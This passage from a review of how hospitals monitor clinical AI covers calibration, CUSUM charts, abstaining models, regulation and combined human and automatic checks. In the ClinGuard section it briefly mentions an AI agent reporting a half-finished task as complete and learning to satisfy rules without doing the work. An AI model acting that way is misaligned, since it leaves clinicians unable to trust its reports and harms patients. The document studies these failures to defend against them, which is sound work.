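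Breaking results down by group can reveal a fault hidden in the average, but each group has fewer outcomes. In Bern, Noori and colleagues tracked the difference in AUROC between men and women over successive 18-day periods. For circulatory failure, the difference peaked at 0.31 and briefly triggered a warning, then shrank. They attributed the spike to small numbers of patients in some periods, which is plausible given that the whole study included only 64 women.

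Calibration needs measures of its own. The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of events by the sum of the predicted risks, and should be 1. The calibration intercept (a) and slope (b) come from fitting a line that relates the observed risk q to the predicted risk p on the log-odds scale:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b · ln(p / (1 − p))

A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Analysts usually estimate the intercept separately, with the slope fixed at 1. An intercept below 0 then means the model overestimates risk on average.

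The table applies these measures to the earlier example, in which better infection control halved sepsis at a hospital while the model's predicted risks stayed the same.

| Measure | Ideal value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Calibration intercept (slope fixed at 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |

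The ratio and the intercept reveal the problem immediately, while the AUROC and the slope barely change. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which discrimination similarly held steady over nine years while calibration worsened. They also cite research on hospital deaths in Maryland, where models stayed effective for more than a year after training. A quarterly report may therefore be enough to detect slow decline, but it would be far too slow for a faulty software update.

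### A cumulative sum chart, patient by patient

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is updated after every patient and retains the evidence from earlier ones. A monthly or quarterly figure is available only when the period ends, and the count then restarts at zero. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, calls risk-adjusted CUSUM charts one of the most widely used tools for monitoring surgical results. The same calculation works for an ICU model that predicts death.

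The chart compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model's predicted risk p is right. Under the second, the true odds of death are R times the predicted odds. Each patient contributes a weight W, where y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, and the chart C adds up the weights without ever going below zero:

W = y · ln R − ln(1 − p + R·p)

C = max(0, previous C + W)

Suppose R = 2 and a patient has a predicted risk of death of 0.2. The predicted odds of death are 1 to 4, and doubling them gives 1 to 2, which is a risk of 0.33. A death is therefore 1.67 times as likely if the odds have doubled as it is if the model is right, so it adds the logarithm of 1.67, which is 0.51, to the chart. Survival is only 0.83 times as likely, and the logarithm of 0.83 is −0.18, so a survival subtracts 0.18. A death at a predicted risk of 0.05 adds more (0.64) because it is more surprising, and a death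 at a predicted risk of 0.5 adds only 0.29.

The floor at zero stops a good run from hiding a later decline. Without it, as *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains, favourable results could build up and delay the signal when performance got worse. The chart signals when it crosses a limit. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care in England and Wales, used a chart of this kind to test for doubled odds of death, and gave limits of 2.9 and 4.6, corresponding to error rates of 5% and 1%. This invented run of 12 patients crosses the lower limit (the figures are rounded):

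| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome | Weight | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Survived | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | Died | +0.51 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.05 | Died | +0.64 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.20 | Survived | −0.18 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.10 | Died | +0.60 | 1.57 |
| 6 | 0.50 | Died | +0.29 | 1.86 |
| 7 | 0.05 | Survived | −0.05 | 1.81 |
| 8 | 0.20 | Died | +0.51 | 2.32 |
| 9 | 0.10 | Survived | −0.10 | 2.23 |
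| 10 | 0.10 | Died | +0.60 | 2.82 |
| 11 | 0.20 | Survived | −0.18 | 2.64 |
| 12 | 0.20 | Died | +0.51 | 3.15 |

This run is extreme because seven patients died when the model predicted about two deaths. If the odds of death had only doubled among patients with a predicted risk of 0.2, the chart would rise by about 0.05 per patient on average and usually take several dozen patients to reach 2.9.

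The 5% error rate applies to a single test that ends with a decision. A chart that runs indefinitely will eventually give a false alarm even if the model is perfect. For patients at a risk of 0.2, a limit of 2.9 produces a false alarm every few hundred patients. A limit of 4.6 produces one every two thousand or more but delays true alarms. Hospitals therefore choose the limit by the average run length, the expected number of patients before a signal. Wittenberg tested more than 100,000 scenarios based on cardiac surgery and found that a change in the mix of patients could almost double the number of false alarms, and that false alarms were more frequent when the average risk was lower. An ICU that begins to admit less severely ill patients would need to recalculate its limit.

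A signal may also mean that care has become worse while the model has stayed the same. ICUs charted actual against predicted deaths to monitor their own care long before anyone used such charts to monitor AI. *Process monitoring in intensive care* (Cockings, Cook and Iqbal, 2006) describes this at a British hospital, with predictions from the APACHE II severity score. If patients die more often than predicted, the model may be underestimating their risk or the unit may be short of nurses, and the chart would look the same either way. The same ambiguity arises when results improve. A chart that tests for halved odds would have signalled after the infection-control programme halved sepsis, when the hospital's results had improved but its model had become less accurate. Somebody has to review the cases to find the cause.

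### Refusing to score an unfamiliar patient

An automatic check on each output can help a patient whose prediction is wrong today, which a chart of past outcomes cannot do. For example, the system could withhold its score when a patient differs too much from those in its training data.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis in ICUs and emergency departments and checks whether each patient's data resemble past cases. The check uses conformal prediction. In the general form of this method, developers store a set of past cases and a measure of how unusual each one is. For a new patient, software computes the same measure and finds the share of cases, including the new one, that are at least as unusual. If nine of 1,000 stored cases are, the share is 10 out of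 1,001, or about 1%. With a cut-off of 5%, the system declines to give a prediction. COMPOSER has two stored sets, one from septic and one from non-septic patients, and labels a patient "indeterminate" if the data do not conform well enough to them.

In ICU data from two American hospital systems, COMPOSER left unscored 25% to 28% of the time windows from patients without sepsis, and 12% to 14% of the windows before or around sepsis. Only about 1% of septic patients had all of the latter windows left unscored, so missing scores alone rarely caused a missed case. At the second hospital's ICU, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is roughly one false alarm an hour instead of six. The developers attribute this reduction to leaving windows unscored, but the two models also handled missing data differently, so the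 comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

The study was retrospective. Two emergency departments in San Diego later adopted COMPOSER. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that its introduction was associated with a 17% relative fall in sepsis deaths. That figure comes from a quality-improvement project and covers the whole system, so it does not isolate the effect of the refusals either.

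Refusing to give a score would be useful in a case like Bern's. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that missing data can give a sick patient a low score and create false confidence. A result of "indeterminate" would at least not reassure anyone. But they admit it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. About a quarter of ICU windows are indeterminate, so a nurse might reasonably learn to ignore the result. The developers suggest separating these cases by cause, so that too little data, for example, prompts further blood tests. They also suggest that a rise in the weekly share of indeterminate cases could trigger a review of the model, so that a check on single patients would also monitor the whole system.

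A model may also abstain on a familiar kind of patient because the evidence conflicts. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* describes a model, built on ICU records, that predicts death from sepsis and flags a patient for clinician review when it cannot predict whether the patient will survive. Either kind of flag can be wrong, so hospitals should rely on such flags only after validating them too, as Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) recommend in *High Time for Pathology AI*.

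Software can check a language model by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. A hospital system in San Diego does this with a model that extracts data for sepsis quality reports. Noori and colleagues found that repeated answers agreed 95% of the time on average, but only 86% of the time when the question was whether the notes described an infection. Looking for disagreement is an easy way to choose cases for a person to review, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

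### After the alarm

The first response to an alarm should be to look for a fault in the data. Faust and colleagues recommend ruling out such faults before considering retraining, and fixing the troponin problem at Mayo required only linking the new code to the old variable. If the data are sound and the predictions are still off, the choices are to recalibrate, retrain or withdraw the model. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review on diabetic kidney disease, recommends adjusting the intercept and slope first, then partially or fully retraining the model only if necessary.

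Recalibration corrects the size of the predicted risks without changing how the model ranks patients. In the infection-control example, subtracting 0.8 from the log-odds turns the predicted 2% into 0.9% and the predicted 30% into about 16%, close to the true 1% and 15%. This takes little data and is easy to reverse, but it cannot help a model that has begun to rank patients badly. It can also change treatment unintentionally. If the hospital gives antibiotics above a 20% risk, the high-risk group now falls below that threshold, so clinicians need to know about the update and reconsider the threshold.

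The danger is worse if a decline in care caused the alarm. If deaths rise because the unit is short of staff, and the data team recalibrates the model to match, the higher death rate becomes the new expected rate. The chart returns to zero, and the hospital loses the only tool that was detecting the problem. Recalibration should therefore wait until clinicians have reviewed the deaths.

Retraining can restore the ranking as well, but it effectively produces a new model, which needs validating like the old one. Guan and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which a model updated on recent patients gets worse at older patterns, such as a rare condition or a particular group of patients. An improvement in the overall AUROC could hide this. Retraining also cannot replace information that no longer arrives. According to the study of the leukaemia model, if two of a model's five inputs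 go missing, retraining on the remaining three is unlikely to help. Recent outcomes also partly reflect treatment that the model's own alerts prompted, which can bias the retrained version.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients that track their own performance and retrain automatically. According to the paper, the models could quickly correct for drift, but the data pipelines and retraining scripts themselves need maintenance and monitoring. In an ICU, changing a model without notice would also make what doctors have learned about when to trust it less reliable.

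Withdrawal is the quickest response and the only one that a hospital can always carry out itself. Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond One-Time Validation*, point out that a hospital can stop using a commercial device but cannot retune it, because retuning requires the manufacturer's technical access and has regulatory consequences. (Some of them work for a company that makes such devices.) Withdrawal stops correct alarms as well as false ones, and staff who have come to rely on an alert may not immediately resume looking for sepsis as they did before. Mayo has an intermediate stage. If scores are a day old, a yellow notice asks clinicians to use the tool at their discretion, and if an input is missing altogether, a red notice tells them not to use it until the team has fixed the fault. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* predicts that some models will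 deteriorate beyond repair, so a hospital should decide before installation how the unit would work without the model.

### What regulators require

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already covers most software that informs treatment in an ICU. The manufacturer must collect and analyse data on the device throughout its life, under a plan that sets indicators and thresholds for reassessing benefits and risks. It must also report serious incidents and any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents that could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the indicators and thresholds, so it does not require CUSUM charts or calibration tracking.

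The AI Act will add monitoring duties specific to AI. Under Article 72, the developer of a high-risk system must monitor its performance after sale and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Makers of medical devices may include this in the monitoring plan that device law already requires. Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If the system may present a risk, they must tell the developer and suspend use. Like the Act's rules on human oversight, these duties will not apply before December 2027.

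In the United States, the main binding duty is to report harm. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), generally within 30 days, if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. Such reporting works poorly for degradation, because somebody first has to connect the harm with the model. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that developers of AI devices plan to monitor performance, but FDA guidance is not binding. The agency can, however, require monitoring for an individual device.

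US law is more specific about updates. Since late 2022 a manufacturer has been able to ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future modifications and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then retrain or recalibrate the model within the plan without a new application each time. This removes one reason for leaving a degraded model in place, if the manufacturer foresaw the kind of change needed.

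Some clinical software is exempt from US device law, and therefore from regulatory oversight, including reporting duties. One condition for this exemption is that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software. However, Noori and colleagues cite the FDA's view that clinicians cannot feasibly oversee every output of generative AI.

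Routine monitoring still seems uncommon. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study from September 2026, finds many proposed techniques for detecting drift but few reports of monitoring systems in operation. Most of the evidence for automatic monitoring therefore concerns how well the methods detect changes in data, and much less concerns whether hospitals that use them harm fewer patients.

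## The case for requiring both checks

An automatic monitor can draw on thousands of patients' records, but it has only what staff and machines have recorded. A nurse knows far more about the patient in front of her, though very little about the previous thousand. People who want both checks argue that each should therefore catch errors that the other cannot. At the ICU in Bern, for example, clinicians reported the frequent early alarms, but the problem with old lactate results showed up only in the log.

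Another reason to require both checks is that each has weaknesses. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, point out that human review depends on attention and often leaves no structured record of the reasons, while automated monitoring typically detects drift across a population after the system has already acted. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, report that one vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million medical encounters a week. Clinicians cannot review that many, so developers use other language models to check the text. But a checking program whose criteria do not cover follow-up instructions could pass a note that omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A person would have to compare the note with the visit to notice the omission.

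### How much a second check adds

Suppose the automatic check misses a share a of the AI's errors and the clinician misses a share c. For each error, let A be 1 if the automatic check misses it and 0 if not, and let C be the same for the clinician. The average of A is then a, and the average of C is c. The product of A and C is 1 only if both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate J. The covariance of A and C is J − a·c. Their correlation r is this covariance divided by their standard deviations, √(a(1 − a)) and √(c(1 − c)). Rearranging gives:

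J = a·c + r·√(a(1 − a)·c(1 − c))

If each check misses 20% of errors and the misses are unrelated (r = 0), 4% of errors pass both, so adding the second check catches another 16 of every 100 errors. If the correlation is 0.5, 12% pass both, and the second check catches only eight more. When both checks have the same miss rate, a correlation of 0.5 halves the benefit of adding the second, and a correlation of 1 removes it.

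A clinician's overall miss rate can therefore be a poor measure of what she adds, because the hospital needs her to catch the errors that the automatic check misses. When r is 0.5, she misses 20% of all errors but 60% of the errors that the automatic check has missed.

The two checks' misses can be correlated even if the clinician never sees the result of the automatic check, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and both checks always catch them, while each check independently misses 40% of the other half. Each check still misses 20% of all errors, but 8% pass both, twice the 4% expected if the misses were uncorrelated. The correlation between the misses is 0.25.

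Adding an automatic check may also change how carefully the clinician looks. Suppose a doctor misses 20% of errors when she works alone, but 50% once she knows that a program is checking too. If the program misses 20% and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, both miss the same error 20% of the time, so the hospital has paid for a second check but catches no more errors than the doctor did alone. The benefit depends on how often both checks miss the same error, which a hospital cannot work out from two miss rates measured separately.

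### Who can stop an output

A hospital with two checks also has to decide what happens when they disagree. It can stop an output if either check flags it, or only if both do. The table compares these rules for two checks that each catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of correct outputs. The columns for r = 0.5 assume the same correlation for misses and false alarms.

| Rule | Errors caught, r = 0 | Errors caught, r = 0.5 | Correct outputs stopped, r = 0 | Correct outputs stopped, r = 0.5 |
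|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Either can stop | 96% | 88% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Both must object | 64% | 72% | 1% | 5.5% |

Stopping an output only when both the algorithm and the clinician object catches fewer errors than a single check, but it also stops very few correct outputs.

The better rule depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the checks are independent. Blocking an output when either check flags it catches 48 errors and blocks about 180 correct outputs. Blocking an output only when both checks flag it catches 32 errors and blocks about 10 correct outputs. The first rule blocks nearly 11 extra correct outputs for each extra error it catches, so it is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least 11 times as much harm as blocking a correct output. If degradation raised the number of wrong outputs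 to 200, that ratio would fall to a little over two. A hospital might therefore block outputs flagged by either check while it suspects degradation, even if it normally requires both flags.

Letting either check stop an output suits recommendations that could do immediate harm and that a doctor can safely set aside. If an AI system recommends a large dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, a dose limit in the software or the doctor's own doubt should be enough to hold it, because the doctor can still choose a dose herself. The same rule could be dangerous for sepsis alerts, because a data check and a nurse would each silence some correct ones. It seems safer to discard an alert only when the data check finds a fault in the data and the nurse also finds the patient well.

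Treatment that follows an alert usually requires a clinician to agree with the alert. In Sepsis Watch, a patient goes on the treatment list only if the system has flagged the patient and the doctor agrees. Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, cite a similar programme at several hospitals, in which nurses remotely monitored patients whom a model had flagged as high-risk and told rapid-response teams about them. The programme reduced mortality, though that result does not show how much the nurses' screening contributed. Requiring agreement is easier to accept here because ward staff can normally call for help without an alert, so patients the model misses can still be treated.

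A hospital could investigate when either check indicates a problem, but require both before acting on the findings. An investigation takes little effort, so a complaint from nurses or a signal on a monitoring chart should be enough to start one. Recalibration could hide a decline in care, so it should require both a signal on the chart and the clinicians' agreement. It is less clear which rule should apply to a temporary pause. If Michigan had required both checks to indicate a problem in April 2020, its nurses' complaints alone would not have been enough to pause the alerts.

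### A trial out of sight

Some hospitals combine the two checks in a silent trial before using a model in patient care. The model runs on current patients in the intended setting, but its predictions do not influence their care. Tonekaboni and colleagues designed such a trial for a 42-bed paediatric ICU at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model estimates a child's risk of deterioration from continuous signals such as heart rate and blood pressure.

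Clinicians play a larger role in this trial than in most because hospitals have no reliable outcome label for deterioration. The developers trained the model to predict cardiopulmonary arrest instead. If the model rates a child as high-risk and no arrest follows, the prediction may have been a false alarm, or staff may have prevented the arrest. The record often doesn't show which happened, so the trial compares the model with the judgement of bedside clinicians.

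The evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but are not responsible for patients' care while they take part. An evaluator scans a code at the bed that identifies the patient, which ensures that the evaluator is physically there. She then places the child in a risk category before a tablet displays the trend in the model's predictions. Once she sees the trend, she drags the latest point to the level she thinks is right, and can add a note explaining why.

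The evaluator records her first estimate before she sees the model's prediction, so the prediction cannot influence it. This should keep her errors from following the model's, although the same faulty sensor could still cause errors in both. The trial also measures the model's influence by comparing her estimates before and after she sees the prediction. If her second estimates are often closer to the model's, clinicians who see predictions in routine use are probably a less independent check than they appear.

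Automatic checks run alongside the clinicians' review. The team runs old signals through the new software and compares the results with those of an existing program, logs system failures, and tests whether performance changes over time or differs by age group or first language. Clinicians' notes help the team explain large disagreements, for example by identifying a complication that the model often misses.

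The paper is a protocol for a six-month trial covering up to 1,200 patients, and it reports no results from that trial. The team had tested the parts separately. On past data, the model's predictions for children about to go on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, differed clearly from those for the unit as a whole. In a speed test, half of the data passed through the software within 4.6 seconds, but the slowest tenth took more than a minute.

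Even a completed trial would leave some disagreements unresolved, because either side could be wrong and a trainee's estimate doesn't show what happened to the patient. The trainees might also catch more errors than a busy doctor would, because they would judge risk without having to treat the patient or answer other alarms.

*The silent trial* reports a completed trial, outside intensive care, of a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's AUROC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 when it ran silently on new patients. The researchers found differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was obstructed and in the format of the images. After they corrected these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. This is good evidence for testing a model silently, but a drop to 0.50 is obvious from the AUROC alone, so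 the trial provides little evidence about how much a clinician's judgement adds.

According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the clinical team should decide after the silent trial whether the model is accurate and useful enough to go live, and continuous monitoring should follow. The trial has to last longer if outcomes are rare or the model predicts far ahead. In practice, researchers run silent trials in hugely varied ways and lack clear guidelines for them, according to a global review reported in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

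### Deciding on an update with AEGIS

A model that passes a silent trial may later need retraining, and someone then has to decide whether the new version is fit to use. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden that makes this decision by rule and refers some cases to clinicians. The software tests every new version on the same patients, whose records it never uses for training. It also computes a drift score, the share of monitored inputs whose distribution has changed significantly on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test corrected for testing many inputs at once.

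The software checks the rules in this table from top to bottom and applies the first one that fits. The thresholds are those used in a test on sepsis, in which the original model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it caught) was 0.723.

| Decision on the new version | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65, or another safety measure below its minimum |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below the original model's |
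| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70, or a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | All checks pass |

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use performs badly on the newest patients or if the drift score exceeds 0.90.

Afdideh and colleagues ran the software on past ICU records through an initial assessment and ten rounds of retraining. Five rounds with new patients from the same hospital all ended in approval. The researchers then constructed five scenarios to trigger particular decisions. Patients from another hospital produced a drift score of 0.41 and conditional approval. In the next round, sensitivity was 0.702, which was above the minimum but 0.021 below the original, so the software referred the version for clinical review. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the test patients, only 59% of the samples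 led to the same decision. This was the lowest figure in any round, so the referral to clinicians came when the rule's decision was least certain. In the last round, deliberately corrupted data from 25,000 patients cut sensitivity to 0.428, and the software rejected the new version and issued an alarm. A rule that checked only whether sensitivity met the minimum would have blocked this version and none of the others.

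One result is less reassuring. In the round after the referral, the software approved a new version with a sensitivity of 0.697, lower than that of the version just referred to clinicians. This round used 100 patients whose measurements the researchers had distorted, and the drift score reached its maximum of 1. The alarm for the old version had gone off, and when this happens the software apparently disregards the comparison with the original model. Afdideh and colleagues argue that a failing old version strengthens the case for deploying an acceptable new one. That may be right, but it also means the software can approve a new version without waiting for a clinician when the incoming data are least familiar. The alarm would presumably prompt staff to investigate, though perhaps only after the new version was in use.

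The researchers tested the drift score more realistically by comparing batches of real patients from two hospitals. With a threshold of 0.30, it flagged none of the batches of 100 patients from the other hospital, 11% of the batches of 200 and all of the batches of 500. It raised no false alarms in 100 batches of each size from the original hospital. An ICU with 200 admissions a month, like the one in Toronto, would take about two and a half months to admit 500 patients.

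The study did not test the clinician's half of the arrangement. The software assigned the label "clinical review", but the study did not measure how clinicians would decide or how much work the referrals would create. The sepsis model was also only a stand-in, and it could not have given an early warning because it used data from each patient's whole ICU stay. The drift score cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, although the test of sensitivity may reveal the effects of such a change.

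### Charting disagreement

AEGIS calls on clinicians when its measurements cross a threshold, so an error that affects none of those measurements does not reach a clinician this way. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose measuring the disagreement between the two checks when the algorithm is an AI judge, a model that grades another AI system's text against written criteria. Clinicians would audit a sample of the same texts, and a chart would track how often they disagreed with the judge, using the cumulative sum method that hospitals use to monitor deaths.

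Suppose clinicians normally disagree with the judge on 10% of audited cases, and the rate doubles to 20%. A chart designed to detect a doubling, with a limit of 2.9, would signal after roughly 50 audited cases on average. At ten audits a week, that would take about five weeks and wouldn't require waiting for patients' outcomes.

The signal would not show whether the AI system had begun to write worse notes, the developer had updated the judge, or the patients had changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled and asking the judge to grade them again. Different verdicts on those cases would show that the judge had changed. Staff would still have to review recent cases, because the fixed set may no longer represent current patients.

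A flat chart can also be misleading. In an example from the same paper, two judges review 100 notes, five of them unsafe, and each agrees with clinicians on 95. One misses all five unsafe notes, while the other catches them but wrongly rejects five safe ones. Both would add five disagreements to the chart. A hospital would therefore need to count missed errors separately from false alarms, and if unsafe notes are rare, it would need a large sample to find any.

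Errors that both sides make are even harder to find because they appear on the chart as agreement, so reviewing only the disputed cases would never uncover them. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of cases where the judge and the first clinician agreed, without seeing the judge's verdict. This takes more staff time, but it is the only part of the proposal that could estimate the joint miss rate.

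AI judges can share errors, so another AI judge may not be an adequate substitute for the clinician, even if it might be cheaper. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system in which panels of models agreed with doctors no more closely than the best single judge did. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the doctors.

The paper reports no trial of disagreement charts. It presents its requirements as proposals whose feasibility and benefits still need testing, so it is unknown whether the charts would detect degradation sooner than existing methods or how many audits a hospital could sustain.

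### Checking each action with ClinGuard

Auditing a sample of cases can reveal a pattern of errors, but it does not protect patients outside the sample. ClinGuard, developed by Wu and colleagues at Duke University, checks every action an AI agent proposes before the agent can carry it out. It is meant for coordinating care, and the main example is finding a nursing facility place for a patient leaving hospital.

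Software checks each proposal to confirm that the agent has permission, every claim points to a source in the record, the action follows hospital policy and nothing required is missing. It then assigns a level of risk and a responsible person. The software can approve the proposal, return it for revision, block it or send it to a member of staff. Where possible, the rules replace vague terms with measurements, so "haemodynamic instability" might mean a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them, so either the software or the clinician can stop them.

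ClinGuard also limits how much the agent may do. A new agent starts in a silent mode, where it drafts actions but cannot carry them out. At the next level, a person must approve each action. Only low-risk administrative tasks can move beyond this level. If near misses, delays or other warning signs increase, a circuit breaker automatically moves the agent down a level and sends the remaining work to staff.

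One of these warning signs is too much agreement. If the software approves every proposal and the hospital has not recently changed its policies, ClinGuard calls for a review, since the agent may have learned to satisfy the rules without doing the work properly. This is a sensible precaution against a check that has stopped working, but it covers only agreement between the agent and the software. A clinician who signed everything would not trigger a review, even though the clinician's signature is the check more vulnerable to this failure.

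Wu and colleagues tested the software with five kinds of deliberate fault, including an invented policy, out-of-date patient information and a half-finished task reported as complete. It caught 91% of 1,000 faults in artificial patient records and 87% of 500 in real hospital records. The researchers had based the faults on the rules the software enforces, so it would probably catch a smaller share of unanticipated errors. The automatic checks took about a tenth of a second per proposal, less than 1% of the total time.

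The test could not measure how many sound proposals the system would approve. No proposal was approved, even among those without a deliberate fault, partly because the records lacked required forms. This is a serious gap because blocking too many correct actions is the main weakness of a system in which either check can stop an action.

Clinicians did not review proposals in live care during the test. Wu and colleagues propose a trial at Duke in which hospital units would switch from usual care to ClinGuard in random order. Each unit would begin in silent mode and then require a person to approve every action that goes outside the hospital. The main outcomes would be the time to find a place and how often staff had to redo work. The trial would compare the whole system with usual care, so even a good result would not show how much the software's checks and the human approval each contributed.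 Measuring the contribution of the software's checks would require some units to use the same agent with human approval but without those checks.

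## The case against relying on the clinician's check

In ClinGuard, a high-risk order stays a draft until a clinician signs it, so the patient's safety depends partly on how carefully the clinician reads it first. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that human vigilance is too unreliable to guarantee the safe use of AI. Their short commentary proposes ways to make clinicians' vigilance more effective rather than to do without it.

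In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can also do harm. A rule that someone must review each decision makes a flawed algorithm look safe, so an agency may adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. When the tool goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the mistake.

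Green writes about government, but a hospital could easily reassure itself in the same way. A committee considering the original Epic Sepsis Model might have been reassured that a doctor decides how to respond to every alert, even though the model gave no alert for the 67% of sepsis cases it missed at Michigan. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that guidance on clinical AI regularly calls for human oversight but seldom explains at what stage people should step in or how a hospital can check that their oversight works. A hospital can therefore follow the guidance without measuring how many errors its clinicians catch.

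### Blame for errors the clinician could not see

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the tool's output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool is right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this arrangement shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

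Christopher Myers, a business professor with a post in anaesthesiology and critical care, calls the burden on physicians "immense, almost superhuman" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a "no-win" position in which doctors have to rely on opaque tools but remain fully accountable for the outcome.

The complaint is most convincing when the clinician had no way of finding the error. In the Bern ICU, a doctor who saw a falsely low score could not have known that an old lactate result had caused it, because researchers discovered this only by analysing the log. Yet the record would show that she had a chance to disagree and did not. Blaming her would not protect the next patient, and it could make the developer, who is better placed to find the fault, less inclined to look for it.

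Errors in generated text can also be hard to see. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, points out that clinicians may have to answer for text they did not fully produce, and that omissions and shifts in emphasis are not always apparent from the draft. Other errors are obvious to anyone who checks, such as a recommendation for a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. It seems fair to hold the doctor responsible for giving that drug, and doing so may make her more careful. How widely the argument about blame applies therefore depends on what share of a model's errors a careful clinician could have spotted.

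### When the AI is usually right

Even visible errors can get past a clinician who has stopped expecting them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable. (Experiments on automation bias measure something slightly different, whether people accept wrong advice.) *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. ICU clinicians often work under all of these conditions.

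*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) cites decades of research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to stay attentive to rare events for more than 30 minutes. This is a serious problem for someone who reads hundreds of AI conversations in a row. The half-hour limit probably doesn't apply directly to an ICU doctor who checks one recommendation between other tasks, but she may still become less vigilant over weeks of seeing correct advice.

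Complacency matters most when a good model degrades. Suppose an AI system gives 100 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 and the doctor catches 60 of them, so 40 reach patients. The developer then improves the system until only 20 in 1,000 are wrong. The doctor now rarely sees an error, reads less closely and catches only six, or 30%. Patients are still better off, because only 14 wrong recommendations reach them. But if the system later degrades to its original error rate while she still catches 30%, 70 will reach them, compared with 40 at the start, because she has learned to trust the system. Her attention might recover as errors became more common, though she would have to notice enough of them first.

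### Too many alarms to check

A clinician also needs time to check the AI's output, and work in an ICU already demands her attention constantly. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted every bedside monitor alarm in five adult ICUs at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. There were more than 2.5 million. About 380,000 were audible, an average of 187 per bed per day. The researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% false.

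At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients for a 12-hour shift would hear 187 alarms from her own patients, or about one every four minutes. Investigating each one for two minutes would take more than six hours. She has to dismiss most of them at a glance, which is usually the right decision because so many are false.

These alarms came from conventional monitors, and an AI system may add few of its own. COMPOSER, for example, raised about one false alarm per patient per day in one ICU data set. But clinicians would receive those few alarms after learning from the others that an alarm probably means nothing. A clinician interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* said of AI used for triage, "if it clutters my 'hot list' with junk then I don't want it". The researchers call systems that need persistently high levels of human attention to work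 "vigilance dependencies".

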